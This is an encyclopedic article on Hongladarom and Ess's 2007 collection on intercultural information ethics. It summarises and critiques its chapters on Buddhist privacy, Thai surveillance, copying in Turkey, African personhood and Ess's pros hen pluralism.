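# "Information Technology Ethics: Cultural Perspectives" (2007), edited by Soraj Hongladarom and Charles Ess

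## What is the book, and why was it made?

*Information Technology Ethics: Cultural Perspectives* (2007) is a collection of fourteen essays on the moral questions that computers, mobile phones and the internet raise in different parts of the world. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, and Charles Ess, a philosopher in Missouri, edited it for Idea Group Reference, an academic publisher in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The twenty contributors write about privacy, the copying of software, unequal access to the internet and the design of databases. They draw on Western philosophy and on Buddhist, Confucian, African and Islamic traditions, and several try to combine two of these traditions in one argument.

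The book belongs to information ethics, the study of moral questions that arise when people produce, store, share and control information. Typical questions are whether a state may link its databases on citizens, whether copying a program without paying for it is theft, and whether anyone owes an internet connection to people who lack one. Hongladarom and Ess often call the field "information and computer ethics". The devices and networks involved are called information and communication technologies (ICTs).

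Intercultural information ethics is a younger branch. The name comes from Rafael Capurro, a philosopher at Stuttgart Media University, who explains it in his *Book Review* (2007) of the collection. In the narrow sense, it covers how digital ICTs affect different cultures and how people within those cultures judge them. In the broad sense, it covers the norms people follow in handling information through any medium, including letters and printed books. In both senses, the work can be descriptive, such as setting out what people in a culture believe about privacy, or normative, arguing about which of those beliefs are justified. Capurro places the book in the narrow category. He dates the field's first international conference to 2004, in Karlsruhe, Germany, a year before the editors began looking for authors.

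### From a London conference to a book

Hongladarom taught philosophy at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and directed its Center for Ethics of Science and Technology. He was mainly interested in how people in developing countries, especially Thailand, take science and technology into their daily lives. He also worked on Buddhist texts. The centre's *Publications of the Center* lists his Thai translation of Shantideva's *A Guide to the Bodhisattva's Way of Life*, a Buddhist classic, published in the same year as the collection.

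Ess was a professor of philosophy and religion at Drury University in Springfield, Missouri. He had published on comparative East-West philosophy, applied ethics and communication through computers. By 2007 he was vice-president of the Association of Internet Researchers.

Hongladarom and Ess both took part in the first conference on Cultural Attitudes towards Technology and Communication (CATaC), held at the Science Museum in London in August 1998. Ess chaired it with Fay Sudweeks of the University of Sydney. In an early call for papers, *Cultural Attitudes*, he invited work on how cultural attitudes hinder or further the spread of global computer networks. CATaC'98's *Program* (1998) lists a talk by Hongladarom on the Thai internet, in a session on East and West on the second afternoon.

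That talk already contained a good part of the book's outlook. In *Global Culture, Local Cultures, and the Internet*, Hongladarom examined two discussions in soc.culture.thai, an online newsgroup. In one, participants criticised Thai political leaders; in the other, they argued over whether Thai should be the group's language, or even its only one. He concluded that the internet was reproducing existing cultural boundaries rather than dissolving them into one world culture. Two threads in one newsgroup are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Still, in 2007 the editors described Hongladarom's 1998 work as the first to document that local cultures can resist what Ess called "computer-mediated colonization", the covert imposition of one culture's values on others through the technology they adopt.

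CATaC became a biennial series. The theme of its fourth meeting, in Karlstad, Sweden, was "Off the shelf or from the ground up?" (call for the *Cultural Attitudes towards Technology and Communication Conference*, 2003). Hongladarom and Ess use both phrases in their preface to contrast ready-made Western software with software built around its users' values.

On 13 April 2005 Hongladarom posted a *call for chapters* (2005) to the Humanist Discussion Group, an email list for scholars in the humanities who work with computers. He gave the book four objectives:

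- to bring culture into the debate on computer and information ethics;
- to contribute to existing discussions and gather the best research;
- to make practitioners and policymakers more sensitive to cultural concerns;
- to stimulate further research on culture's role in the field.

The intended readers were academics and professionals in philosophy, cross-cultural studies, library science, management, education, sociology and computing, along with executives and policymakers who face these questions across borders. That is a very wide audience for a book with several chapters that rely on Heidegger, Confucius or Buddhist metaphysics. Hongladarom asked for comparative studies of particular issues, theory, and religious perspectives, including Buddhist, Islamic and Confucian ones.

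Authors had until 31 May to send a proposal of two to five pages, but Hongladarom extended the deadline to 20 June in a second call (2005). Full chapters were due at the end of September and then went to blind review. The editors planned to publish in 2006, but Ess announced the finished book on the same email list on 31 January 2007, under the heading *new volume on information ethics* (2007).

In the call, Hongladarom wrote only of "cross-cultural approaches" to information ethics. By the time of the preface, the editors had adopted Capurro's term and presented the book as an introduction to a new field of study.

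### The case for looking beyond Western ethics

Hongladarom and Ess complained that nearly all books and research in information ethics dealt with events in the West and took their concepts from Western moral and political philosophy. Meanwhile, the internet had spread far beyond the West, and they wrote that it now had as many users in Asia and the Pacific Rim as in North America. They cite no figures for this, and the sentence is almost the same in the 2005 call and the 2007 preface, so it describes 2005 at the latest. When Ess announced the book, he estimated that about a sixth of humanity was online. Scholars outside the West had only recently begun to write on information ethics, and there was hardly any work yet that connected East and West.

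To fill this gap, the editors wanted some contributions to judge disputed practical matters such as intellectual property and privacy. They wanted others to address theoretical questions about what culture and technology are, how each affects the other, and how to settle conflicts between moral frameworks. They also hoped authors would find problems that exist only, or mainly, outside the West.

The editors consider the objection that studying cultural perspectives may be unnecessary if the same devices and programs are making the world more alike anyway. Their example is software piracy. People in some culture might regard copying a program as a way of honouring its maker, whom they believe acted out of generosity, but the maker still loses income. It might then seem better to protect producers everywhere under one ethical system, presumably a Western one, since much of the software comes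 from the West.

Hongladarom and Ess reply that a technology always enters an existing society. A computer runs the same way in Thailand as in the United States, but the relations between people and their communities are different there. Case studies that Ess had collected with Sudweeks showed that local values persisted in many countries after imported ICTs became established. Thai Buddhists usually look to their religion for moral guidance, so ethical vocabulary would not work as intended in a Thai debate on privacy if it came only from Immanuel Kant, who based morality on respect for persons as ends in themselves, or from John Stuart Mill, who based it on the general happiness.

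This rests on a more general premise, that nobody can judge from a neutral position outside every culture. The editors draw too much from that premise. A principle that Europeans first worked out could still be correct in Bangkok, and the editors hold that software piracy is wrong everywhere. The Thai example does support a narrower claim about justification, that people are more likely to accept a shared rule when they can reach it by reasons from their own tradition. The editors hope for what they call "resonance", in which different traditions reach closely parallel conclusions while their reasons stay different.

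### The fourteen chapters

The book opens with a long preface in which the editors summarise each chapter, point out links between the chapters and sketch what a global information ethics would need. Eight chapters follow under the title "Theoretical Concerns" and six under "Specific Viewpoints". Hongladarom wrote chapter 8, while Ess wrote none of the chapters. The preface relies repeatedly on a paper by Ess that was then in press.

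Half of the chapters concern moral status, autonomy, privacy, copying and personhood. Johnny Hartz Søraker writes on the moral status of information, Theptawee Chokvasin on mobile phones and autonomy, and Dan Burk on copyright and privacy law. Hongladarom and Pirongrong Ramasoota Rananand both write on privacy, Barbara Paterson on computing and African ideas of the person, and Gonca Telli Yamamoto and Faruk Karaman on business ethics and copying in Turkey. Thailand is heavily represented, with four chapters by Thai authors.

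Many contributors reject technological instrumentalism, the view that technologies are neutral tools that carry no cultural or moral values. In *The Mediating Effect of Material Cultures as Human Hybridization* (2007), Lorenzo Magnani draws on a theory of the mind to argue that human beings are already hybrids of biology and technology, because they have always handed over part of their thinking to external objects, from notched bones to computers. He fears that people who live so closely with their devices may come to treat one another as mere means, and he hopes exchange between cultures can counter this.

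In *Culture and Technology* (2007, reprinted 2008), Thomas Herdin, Wolfgang Hofkirchner and Ursula Maier-Rabler of the University of Salzburg hold that technology and society influence each other, and that technology is part of culture. Their position falls between two older theories, technological determinism, which holds that technology drives social change, and social constructivism, which holds that society decides what a technology becomes. They rank societies on a scale from "information-friendly" to "information-restrictive", and they treat cultures as mixed and porous, not confined within national borders. They also concede that "culture" is so loosely defined that it has become a buzzword in debates on ICTs.

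Maja van der Velden's *Invisibility and the Ethics of Digitalization* (2007) offers the most concrete evidence against neutrality. It examines two systems whose designers started from values and wrote software to fit them. One was built for Indymedia, a network of independent journalists committed to open publishing. The network's founders had to build that commitment into the code, starting with Active, an Australian program that served it in Seattle in 1999. Later versions follow local conditions, such as Germany's ban on racist and revisionist speech. The other system is TAMI (text, audio, movies and images), an Aboriginal database in northern Australia. People with little or no literacy can use it, and its designers imposed no single scheme of categories, so Aboriginal and Western users can each add an interface suited to how they organise knowledge.

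Several chapters concern the digital divide, the gap between people who have the access and skills to use ICTs and those who do not. Frances Grodzinsky and Herman Tavani connect it with democracy in *Online Communities, Democratic Ideals, and the Digital Divide* (2007). Online communities form around shared interests rather than a place, and Grodzinsky and Tavani weigh their possible benefits to democracy against the damage they may do to neighbourhoods. They argue that internet access is a positive right, which obliges others to provide it and not merely to refrain from interfering.

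Lynette Kvasny argues that access to computers is not enough to remedy the digital divide. American schools, libraries and homes gained many computers in the 1990s, and the divide in the United States was closing by the usual measures. In *The existential significance of the digital divide for America's historically underserved populations* (2007), Kvasny objects that such statistics rely on ready-made groups of "have-nots", and that talk of helping these people carries an implicit belief in their inferiority. She studied low-income residents of a mainly African American community. One father there described the internet as a white man's invasion of his home, which taught his family to want "stuff" that he could not provide. A single remark cannot establish how common this feeling is, but it shows that people can feel worse off even when official figures count their household as having access.

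Pattarasinee Bhattarakosol looks at harms that information technology brought to Thailand. She compares older Thai society to a function-oriented programming language, because when a colleague fell ill, someone else took over the work, and present-day society to an object-oriented one, because each task now requires one person's user name and password, which nobody else may borrow. In *Interactions among Thai Culture, ICT, and IT Ethics* (2007) she identifies family background as the main influence on how ethically people use ICTs. She proposes strengthening families and giving children religious instruction, beginning with small pilot projects. This proposal depends on her assumption that the moral precepts of religion stay fixed while everything else in Thai culture shifts with technology. Near the end of the preface, the editors mistakenly credit the proposal to Chokvasin.

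Bernd Carsten Stahl, Simon Rogerson and Amin Kashmeery, all at British universities, wrote the chapter on healthcare, *Current and Future State of ICT Deployment and Utilization in Healthcare* (2007, reprinted 2008). They argue that the ethical sensitivity of medical ICTs varies from culture to culture, and they examine six scenarios in which British practice conflicts with Middle Eastern values. The scenarios are partly speculative, as Hongladarom and Ess acknowledge, because Stahl and his colleagues wrote them to prepare for fieldwork they had yet to carry out in Britain and a Middle Eastern country. The editors discuss the chapter among the theoretical ones, but in the published table of contents it is chapter 12, in the second part.

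## What do the Buddhist, Confucian and African chapters argue?

In *Analysis and Justification of Privacy from a Buddhist Perspective* (2007), Hongladarom argues that Buddhists can justify privacy even though they deny that a separate individual ultimately exists. Most Western defences of privacy protect such an individual, who has a sphere of their own. Hongladarom makes the same argument in *Philosophical Foundations of Privacy* (2009), a report for the Thailand Research Fund.

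### Privacy without a self

Hongladarom starts from the Thai government's plan to issue every citizen with a "smart" identity card containing a microchip. Thais had long carried identity cards, but the new one could hold far more data, and there was talk of adding tax numbers and health records. Thailand had no specific law on personal information, so in principle the government could do whatever it wanted with the data. Hongladarom feared discrimination against ethnic minorities and higher insurance costs for people whose records showed a risk of disease.

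To say what would be wrong with this, a Buddhist first has to explain why privacy matters if it belongs to the self and there is no self, since there seems to be nothing for it to protect. Hongladarom answers with two classical thinkers, one from each of the main branches of Buddhism.

Nagasena, a monk whom Capurro dates to about 150 BC, represents the Theravada branch, to which most Thai Buddhists belong. In *The Questions of Milinda* he debates a Greek king, who believes that a "living principle" inside each person looks out through the senses, as someone in a palace can look out of any window. Nagasena replies that if the senses were like windows, the living principle could see through the ear or taste through the eye, which it cannot. Sight arises from the eye and a visible object, and the other perceptions arise in the same way, so there is no soul behind them.

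Nagasena's reply is less conclusive than Hongladarom suggests. A person can hear through a telephone and see through a window without being able to swap the two, and an inner perceiver might likewise have a separate channel for each sense. But the king still has to explain what the living principle adds when the eye and the object already account for sight.

The Mahayana philosopher Nagarjuna (c. AD 150 to 250) taught two truths, one conventional and one ultimate. Hongladarom explains the difference with two sentences about himself. In "I weigh 76 kilograms", the word "I" refers to a body. In "I am trying to understand what Nagarjuna means", it refers to a passing train of thought. Both sentences can be true at the conventional level of everyday language and dealings. The mistake is to infer a further "I" that owns the body and the thoughts and binds them together. At the ultimate level,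 nobody who analyses the self finds such an "I". Hongladarom insists that the two truths are two ways of understanding a single reality, so a Buddhist has no reason to treat the everyday self as unimportant.

Hongladarom places privacy at the conventional level and justifies it as an instrument for living together democratically. Citizens need some space to live, think and communicate freely if they are to take part in public decisions as equals, and a state that routinely reads their email gains an unfair power over them. Hongladarom sees no need to call privacy an inalienable right. Privacy would make no sense for a Buddha, who is omniscient and can read anyone's thoughts but is also full of compassion, so nobody has anything to fear.

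This argument rests mainly on the premise about democracy, which a secular reader could accept without any Buddhism. The appeal to Nagasena and Nagarjuna shows only that someone who denies the self can consistently defend privacy. Hongladarom and Ess add that Buddhists have positive grounds for treating people as equals, because they hold each person responsible for their own liberation. The doctrine of no-self can also lead to different ethical concerns. In *Intercultural Information Ethics* (2008), Capurro discusses the Japanese scholar Toru Nishigaki, whose main ethical concern is how information technology changes communities, and much less how it endangers the self.

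In the 2009 report, Hongladarom also disputes Göran Collste's argument that privacy is a universal value because every culture consists of individuals. Hongladarom objects that this would require the individual to exist as a distinct metaphysical entity. But by his own account Collste relies only on a person's "construction of an 'I'", which Buddhists accept at the conventional level, so the two views may be closer than Hongladarom thinks.

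An official who treats privacy as an instrument might set it aside whenever another instrument seemed to work better. Hongladarom anticipates this worry and replies that all values are tools, and that the mind imposes the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic values on reality. This does not help much with the identity card, because someone still has to decide when the police may search the database, and calling all values tools gives no more guidance about that than calling only some of them tools.

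He also asks why people invade privacy. According to Hongladarom and Ess, in the 2007 chapter he blames greed for power and material gain, and proposes cultivating love and compassion and weakening the ego, from which greed comes. In 2009 he describes the cause as a lack of compassion. Employers install surveillance devices because they suspect their staff of idling, and some employees do idle, but he argues that neither side would need the devices if each cared about the other. His proposal adds to legal protection and does not replace it. Legal protection is still needed because citizens cannot check whether the people who run a database are compassionate.

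Hongladarom later expanded the theory into a book, *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016). According to an interview with him in the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* (2021), the book presents privacy as a "skillful means" to goals that are both enlightened and democratic. "Skillful means" is a Buddhist term for something people value because it leads towards enlightenment.

### Surveillance and the law in Thailand

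In *Information Privacy in a Surveillance State* (2007, reprinted 2008), Pirongrong Ramasoota Rananand, a colleague of Hongladarom's at Chulalongkorn University, examines what Thais have done about privacy. Rananand concludes that privacy is arguably emerging as an ethic in Thailand, but that the state's long-standing surveillance greatly hinders it.

That practice goes back to the tattooing of people's wrists, and Rananand treats the smart card as its modern form. According to Hongladarom and Ess's summary of the chapter, the government first justified the card as a way to curb violence in the Muslim-majority provinces near Malaysia, and Rananand found no public criticism of it. The law protected government information well but gave personal information hardly any protection, so officials could combine records from different departments to learn a great deal about someone without their knowledge.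 Traditional peasant houses had private spaces for family activities and rituals, but separate rooms for individuals became common only recently.

The two published summaries of Rananand's findings on public opinion conflict. Hongladarom and Ess describe general apathy, while Capurro writes that the Thai public is aware of the importance of controlling personal information, particularly online, to limit state surveillance. Both could be partly right if awareness was concentrated among internet users. Another Thai scholar, Krisana Kitiyadisai, gives this reading some support in a 2005 article, which describes an urban, educated middle class that was rapidly becoming westernised, in a country where few people had heard of privacy as a right. Thai law did not recognise human rights as such until 1999.

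Hongladarom argues about what Buddhists could consistently support, not what they support now, so Rananand's evidence does not refute him. The relatively affluent Thais in Rananand's account already saw privacy as an instrument, as Hongladarom recommends, and users from poorer groups seemed willing to give it up for economic benefit. This exposes a weak point in his theory. He values privacy for the sake of democracy, but people who see it as an instrument can still value economic benefit more.

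Thailand now has the data protection law whose absence worried Hongladarom in 2007. The email provider Codamail reports that the Personal Data Protection Act, influenced by the European Union's data protection regulation, took effect in June 2022, and that the regulator began to impose fines in 2024. Privacy International's *State of Privacy Thailand* (2019) records that the interim constitution issued after the coup of May 2014 did not refer to privacy and data protection, though the present constitution guarantees privacy. Much of the surveillance that worried Rananand continues. The National Intelligence Act of 2019 lets the authorities collect data without a judge's approval, the Computer Crime Act gives them broad powers to monitor and block content, and buyers of SIM cards must register.

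### Autonomy on the mobile phone

Theptawee Chokvasin's *Mobile Phone and Autonomy* concerns autonomy, or self-government, which many Western philosophers regard as the reason privacy matters. Kant thought people are autonomous when they follow a moral law that their own reason gives them. Jürgen Habermas, a later German philosopher of democracy, ties autonomy to public discussion, in which people give one another reasons for what they believe and do. Chokvasin finds a Buddhist counterpart in *attasammapanidhi*, the ability to set oneself on the right course. In Capurro's account, this freedom depends on seeing that things are impermanent and on not clinging to an individual self.

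Chokvasin argues that mobile phone users have neither kind of autonomy. He draws on Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology leads people to see everything, including one another, as a resource on call. Because a mobile phone reaches its owner directly, people who know that someone has one expect an answer at any time. The owner accepts this because it is efficient, and so joins a network in which a person's value lies in being reachable. Chokvasin calls the result "concrete" autonomy, in contrast to the "abstract" autonomy of Kant, Habermas and the Buddhists. Phone users may treat each other with apparent respect, but they do so to keep their own place in the network.

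According to Hongladarom and Ess, Chokvasin even claims that people cannot publicly give reasons in the space that personal phones create. This is hard to believe, since two people can argue by telephone. They lack an audience, but that matters for Habermas and not obviously for Kant or a Buddhist. Chokvasin's point about constant availability is more persuasive and does not depend on the claim about reasons. Someone who must always answer has less freedom to direct their own life.

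### Can a file have moral status?

A being has moral status if people ought to take its well-being into account for its own sake. Most theories grant this status only to living things. In *The moral status of information and information technologies* (2007), Johnny Hartz Søraker draws on East Asian thought to argue that some information should have it too. Classical Confucians understood a person through relationships, as someone's child, friend or subject, while much Western philosophy begins with a self-contained individual. Søraker extends the Confucian idea to objects, arguing that an object can acquire moral status through its relation to a person if it is both irreplaceable and constitutive, meaning that it forms part of who the person is.

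Suppose a man keeps thirty years of diaries, letters and family photographs on one laptop, and often goes back to them to remember what he promised and to whom. A thief wipes the disk, and no copy exists. The archive was part of the man's practical identity, his working sense of who he is and what he has to do. On Søraker's theory, it therefore had moral status, and the thief has damaged the man himself. A film he had bought and stored on the same disk was replaceable and not part of his practical identity, so it had no such status. If his daughter turns out to have a complete backup, the archive was replaceable too, and the thief has destroyed ordinary property.

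The theory explains why the loss of a diary can feel like an injury while the loss of a film does not. It is less clear that the archive needs any moral status of its own, since it has no well-being to consider and everything wrong with wiping the disk is a wrong to the man. The condition of irreplaceability also has the odd consequence that her father's archive would lose its moral status if the daughter made a backup. Hongladarom and Ess describe Søraker's position as a middle one, in which such objects have moral status but no moral standing in themselves. That makes the theory easier to accept, and brings it closer to the familiar view that people should not destroy what others hold dear.

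Søraker and Dan Burk both wrote about Confucian thought while working outside East Asia, Søraker at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Burk at the University of Minnesota Law School. Burk uses Confucian thought as one of several contrasts with Western law.

### Two Western models of law

In *Privacy and Property in the Global Datasphere* (2007, reprinted 2008), Burk sees two Western approaches competing for dominance in the law on copying and personal data. The American approach is utilitarian. It justifies copyright only to the extent that the public gains from the works copyright encourages. The continental European approach is deontological, which means that it rests on duties and rights whatever the consequences. It gives authors a right to their creative works because those works reflect their personality. Privacy law divides along similar lines. The United States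 regulates one sector at a time and has avoided a general data protection law, whereas the European Union has a comprehensive system based on strong individual rights.

The United States and Europe have each exported their rules through treaties. Burk thinks the American model has prevailed in copyright and the European model in data protection, partly because EU law forbids sending personal data to countries with weaker safeguards. A country that wants to trade has to adopt one model or the other.

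Burk points out that both models share assumptions about individuals and creativity that many cultures do not. Confucian scholars valued emulating revered classics above novelty and saw copying as a virtue. For the Maori of New Zealand, a creative work belongs to the tribe or group, and in many Native American tribes particular families may control cultural property. Burk considers the prospects for such diversity "relatively bleak" unless the politics of treaties changes drastically.

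The Confucian example does not show that a Confucian would approve of software piracy, though reverence for old texts may make copying seem less shameful. A student who copies out a classic wants to absorb it and honour its author, while someone who buys a pirated spreadsheet program usually wants to save money. Burk's forecast has held up better. Thailand's data protection act, which shows European influence, is the kind of borrowing he expected.

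Hongladarom used Burk's comparison in 2009 and thought the gap between the two Western models was narrower than it looks. An American and a European would agree that peering into someone's house violates the owner's privacy, and would differ mainly over why. If that is right, a country could adopt a European rule and still defend it with Buddhist or Confucian arguments. Burk's worry would then apply mainly to places where people want a different rule, such as ownership by the tribe.

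### Copying in Turkey

People can also ignore a rule that their government has adopted. In *Business Ethics and Technology in Turkey*, Gonca Telli Yamamoto and Faruk Karaman trace the widespread copying of software to several sources. The nomadic Turkish peoples of central Asia had little notion of private property, especially in intangible things. Islam forbids theft, but many Turks feel that the rich West has taken advantage of poorer Muslim countries and regard copying its products as fair retaliation. The westernising reforms of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic, did not change these attitudes. Capurro notes in his summary that even Western-oriented Turks see no ethical issue in copying intellectual property.

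Hongladarom and Ess present Turkey as a partial counterexample to Burk. It is only partial because Burk predicts which laws will spread, while Yamamoto and Karaman report how people behave, and a government can sign every copyright treaty while its citizens go on copying. Yamamoto and Karaman also list economic and social obstacles to paying for software, which makes it difficult to tell how much culture contributes. If Turks stopped copying as they grew richer, their nomadic ancestry would look like a poor explanation for the copying. Yamamoto and Karaman do not expect a universal ethic of information technology to emerge soon.

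### African personhood and the computer

In *We Cannot Eat Data* (2007), Barbara Paterson makes the broadest criticism of the technology itself. Paterson, who worked at the Marine Biology Research Institute of the University of Cape Town, combines computer ethics with ecology. Paterson argues that computer ethicists tend to assume progress is linear and inevitable, so they accept that poor countries need computers in order to develop. They forget that computers came from one particular culture.

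As Hongladarom and Ess retell it, Paterson's history begins with the mechanistic philosophy of the seventeenth century and with Thomas Hobbes, who pictured society as a collection of separate individuals. Enlightenment thinkers built their science and economics on similar ideas, and industrialists built the machines. The computer continues this tradition, as a physical device that carries out abstract, formal operations. Paterson contrasts the tradition with an African view that people become persons by taking part in a community and in the natural world. He cites the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who concluded that "personhood is something at which individuals could fail".

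Paterson fears three consequences for Africa. People who use the internet only to hear from others like themselves may deepen ethnic divisions. Governments that inherited authoritarian institutions from colonial rule may use computers to tighten their control. Computerisation also encourages people to see nature as a stock of measurable resources, which spreads the Western habits of consumption that have already caused global warming and extinctions.

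The first two fears do not depend on where the computer came from, since a dictator can misuse a database whatever its designers believed. The argument for the third, which does depend on the computer's origin, has a gap. A device can remain in use after the philosophy behind it has faded, and designers can build software around quite different ideas of knowledge, as the Aboriginal database TAMI shows. Paterson would probably welcome the example, having called for African values to reshape the design and use of ICTs. Paterson's proposed framework for this work is the Earth Charter, an international declaration that treats environmental protection, human rights, fair development and peace as interdependent. According to Capurro, Paterson prefers it to the declaration of the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society because it addresses a broader public.

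Burk draws on a related idea, *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic that puts the community's welfare first. He offers it as an alternative to Western privacy law, which puts the individual first. Neither he nor Paterson resolves a difficulty that Menkiti's remark creates for privacy. If people earn personhood through their community, someone the community has rejected may have the weakest claim to be left alone, even though they may need it most. A defender of *ubuntu* could answer that a good community owes protection to its outcasts too, but a data protection law would still have to specify what outcasts can demand when their community fails to protect them.

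## How do the editors connect the traditions without merging them?

Hongladarom and Ess want an information ethics that people can use across borders, and they do not think this requires everyone to share a philosophy. In their preface, they build their theory on agreements between people whose philosophies differ. A Thai Buddhist and a German lawyer, for example, may both want the state to stop reading people's email, though neither would accept the other's account of what a person is.

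The editors adopt ethical pluralism, the view that several moral traditions can be legitimate and connected without being the same. They reject monism, the view that one code is right for everybody, and relativism, the view that no moral standard applies beyond the culture that accepts it. Monists tend to assume that the right code is their own. In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Ess (2020) argues that relativists contradict themselves when they demand tolerance from everyone, because that is a universal rule. He adds that they give up on a global ethics at the outset and leave people in a conflict with nothing to appeal to but force. The charge of contradiction applies only to relativists who demand universal tolerance. The other two points are good reasons to hope that relativism is false, but they don't show that it is.

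### From "no neutral standpoint" to resonance

The editors reject a single Western ethic for the whole world because they hold that everyone judges from within a culture, but they still allow moral judgement across cultures. Globalisation has blurred the boundaries between cultures and given them common problems, and the editors think each tradition can adapt until its conclusions agree with those of the others.

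The editors cite *The View from Nowhere* (1986), by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, for the premise and say that he argues "precisely this point", but this is at most half of his position. Nagel asks how people can combine their own point of view with a more objective view of the whole world, including themselves. He thinks they can gradually become more objective by relying less on the peculiarities of their own position, although a fully objective picture would leave out what an experience is like for the person having it. In ethics, he uses this method to defend reasons that hold for everyone, such as that pain is bad whoever feels it. His book therefore gives little support to the editors' case against a single ethic.

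The editors also call resonance "alignment" or "harmony". Besides privacy, they give the example of *attasammapanidhi*, the Buddhist self-direction that Chokvasin discusses. They compare it with Plato's *cybernetes*, a ship's pilot who stands for good moral judgement because he finds the right course and corrects his mistakes. A Buddhist and a Platonist would describe the self that steers quite differently.

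In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, Ess (2007) takes his model of resonance from the Japanese philosopher Kitarō Nishida. For Nishida, two people come to know each other through how each responds to the other, while their minds remain entirely separate. Ess also relies on the German scholar Rolf Elberfeld, who found metaphors of harmony and resonance in Plato and in Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist writing. Such a widely shared metaphor may make the theory easier to introduce in many places, but it doesn't specify how close two conclusions must be to count as resonant.

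Hongladarom and Ess contrast resonance with the overlapping consensus of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. As they describe it, citizens of one state set aside their metaphysical beliefs and deal with one another according to political expediency. The editors' own dialogue includes all parties' metaphysical beliefs and extends to countries that are neither liberal nor democratic.

The difference in scope is real, but the rest of the contrast is overstated. Rawls wants citizens to settle basic constitutional questions with reasons that do not depend on one religion, but he calls the consensus "overlapping" because each citizen also supports it from within their own religion or philosophy. He distinguishes it from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits. Ess blurred this distinction in 2020 when he wrote that overlapping consensus supports a *modus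 vivendi* between groups who live side by side with little contact. A Buddhist and a Kantian who endorse the same privacy law, each for their own reasons, are close to what Rawls had in mind. The editors add a conversation about those reasons, which they hope will produce new hybrid theories.

### Is software piracy wrong everywhere?

The editors' own example is a hard test for this theory, because they condemn software piracy everywhere and also want each culture to reason from its own sources. They imagine a culture whose people copy programs as a form of homage. Suppose these people search their tradition carefully and find nothing against it. According to Hongladarom and Ess, the parties to a dialogue look for ways in which their systems "could or could not be aligned", so a dialogue can fail. But the editors have ruled out failure on piracy by deciding the conclusion in advance, which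 leaves these people free to choose only their reasons for it.

Every tradition has some rule against theft, but whether copying software is theft is disputed, because the maker still has the program afterwards. The editors therefore can't rely on that shared rule, even if they say they are only making a prediction. The Turkish chapter describes people who accept the Islamic ban on theft and copy software anyway.

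Ess's *Cybernetic Pluralism* suggests a different answer. It separates minimal agreements, which people can reach out of shared economic interest, from the more demanding search for resonance, and it places respect for intellectual property among the minimal agreements. In that case a government can ban piracy because it wants to trade, without needing a Confucian reason. But this justifies the ban only where a country gains from it, and a country that imports nearly all its software might do better by copying.

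In the same article, Ess concedes that people cannot resolve every conflict, and he cites the American and European approaches to copyright as an intractable one. The example is odd because Americans and Europeans both prohibit piracy and disagree only about why, which fits the idea of resonance.

The argument about privacy follows the same pattern as the one about piracy. Hongladarom defines the theorist's task as finding a justification of privacy that respects different traditions and that everyone can rationally accept, so he has decided before the search begins that privacy deserves a justification. That is reasonable in itself, since people often know that something is wrong before they can say why. But a dialogue on these terms tests only the reasons for a rule, not the rule itself.

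### Many practices, one norm

Ess worked out a fuller theory in a 2006 article, "Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics". He came to call it *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one". The idea comes from Aristotle's remarks on language. Some words have unrelated meanings, such as "bat" (the animal or the sports equipment), but the meanings of "healthy" are connected. A diet is healthy because it produces health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. These meanings are distinct, but both refer to the health of a body.

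Ess applies this to ethics. When two cultures seem to disagree, he looks for a norm that could underlie both practices and asks whether different circumstances explain why the practices differ. If so, the cultures share a norm but interpret it differently. Judging whether that interpretation is fair takes *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical judgement, because no formula can settle the question. People acquire this judgement through experience, and it can be wrong. Competent judges may also disagree. Ess finds a parallel in Joseph Chan's work on Confucian ethics. According to Chan, if two people of developed humanity reach opposite conclusions after careful thought, Confucians would respect both.

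Ess illustrates the method with the care of old people with kidney disease. An American with good insurance can expect dialysis at any age. In Britain, by his account, the national health service stopped paying for it at 65. In a community in the Canadian Arctic early in the twentieth century, old people who could no longer contribute might choose to die. Ess interprets all three practices as applications of one norm, the health and well-being of the community, under different material conditions.

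This is plausible for the Arctic and perhaps for Britain. It fits the United States poorly, because an insured American receives dialysis as a paying individual, and an uninsured neighbour may not receive it. Ess can include the American case only because "the well-being of the community" is vague enough to cover almost any policy.

The Association of Internet Researchers provides a more convincing case. It began writing ethical guidelines in 2000 with a committee of twenty that included members from Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. Ess recounts that the committee asked when researchers may record people in public places. Norway restricted this much more tightly than the United States, but in both countries the answer depended on what the people involved expected. This shared norm is specific enough to be useful, since a researcher in a third country knows to find out what people there expect.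 Ess acknowledges that this example, like his early comparison of American and European privacy law, covers only Western countries.

In the same article he credits Hongladarom's 1998 talk on the Thai internet as the "first model" of the theory. Hongladarom had borrowed a distinction from the American political theorist Michael Walzer. A "thick" morality is tied to a particular community's history and way of life, while a "thin" one consists of the few abstract ideas, such as justice and freedom, that strangers can share. Hongladarom described the internet as a thin global culture, with English as its common language, beneath which a thick Thai culture could flourish. This only partly resembles *pros hen* pluralism, because people can write to each other in English without sharing any moral aim.

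Ess's main example comparing East and West is privacy. Westerners usually treat it as an individual right. He writes that people in China and Thailand have mainly protected the privacy of the family or group, and that some Japanese Pure Land Buddhists voluntarily share their most shameful secrets to overcome the self. Limited data protection was nevertheless emerging in Thailand, China and Hong Kong, largely to support online commerce. Ess concludes that East and West both aim at privacy but interpret it in their own ways.

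The evidence for a shared norm is weak, because a government can pass a data protection law for the sake of trade without caring about privacy. In *Cybernetic Pluralism*, Ess uses these developments as an example of both mere economic agreement and *pros hen* pluralism, though they cannot easily be both.

In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess also applies the theory to Hongladarom's chapter. He treats the Western view that the self is ultimately real and the Buddhist view that it exists only at the conventional level as two interpretations of one notion of the self. This takes the method too far, because two policies can serve the same norm, but someone who says that the self is ultimately real contradicts someone who denies it. The two could still agree about privacy, which is enough for the preface's argument.

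### Critics and replies

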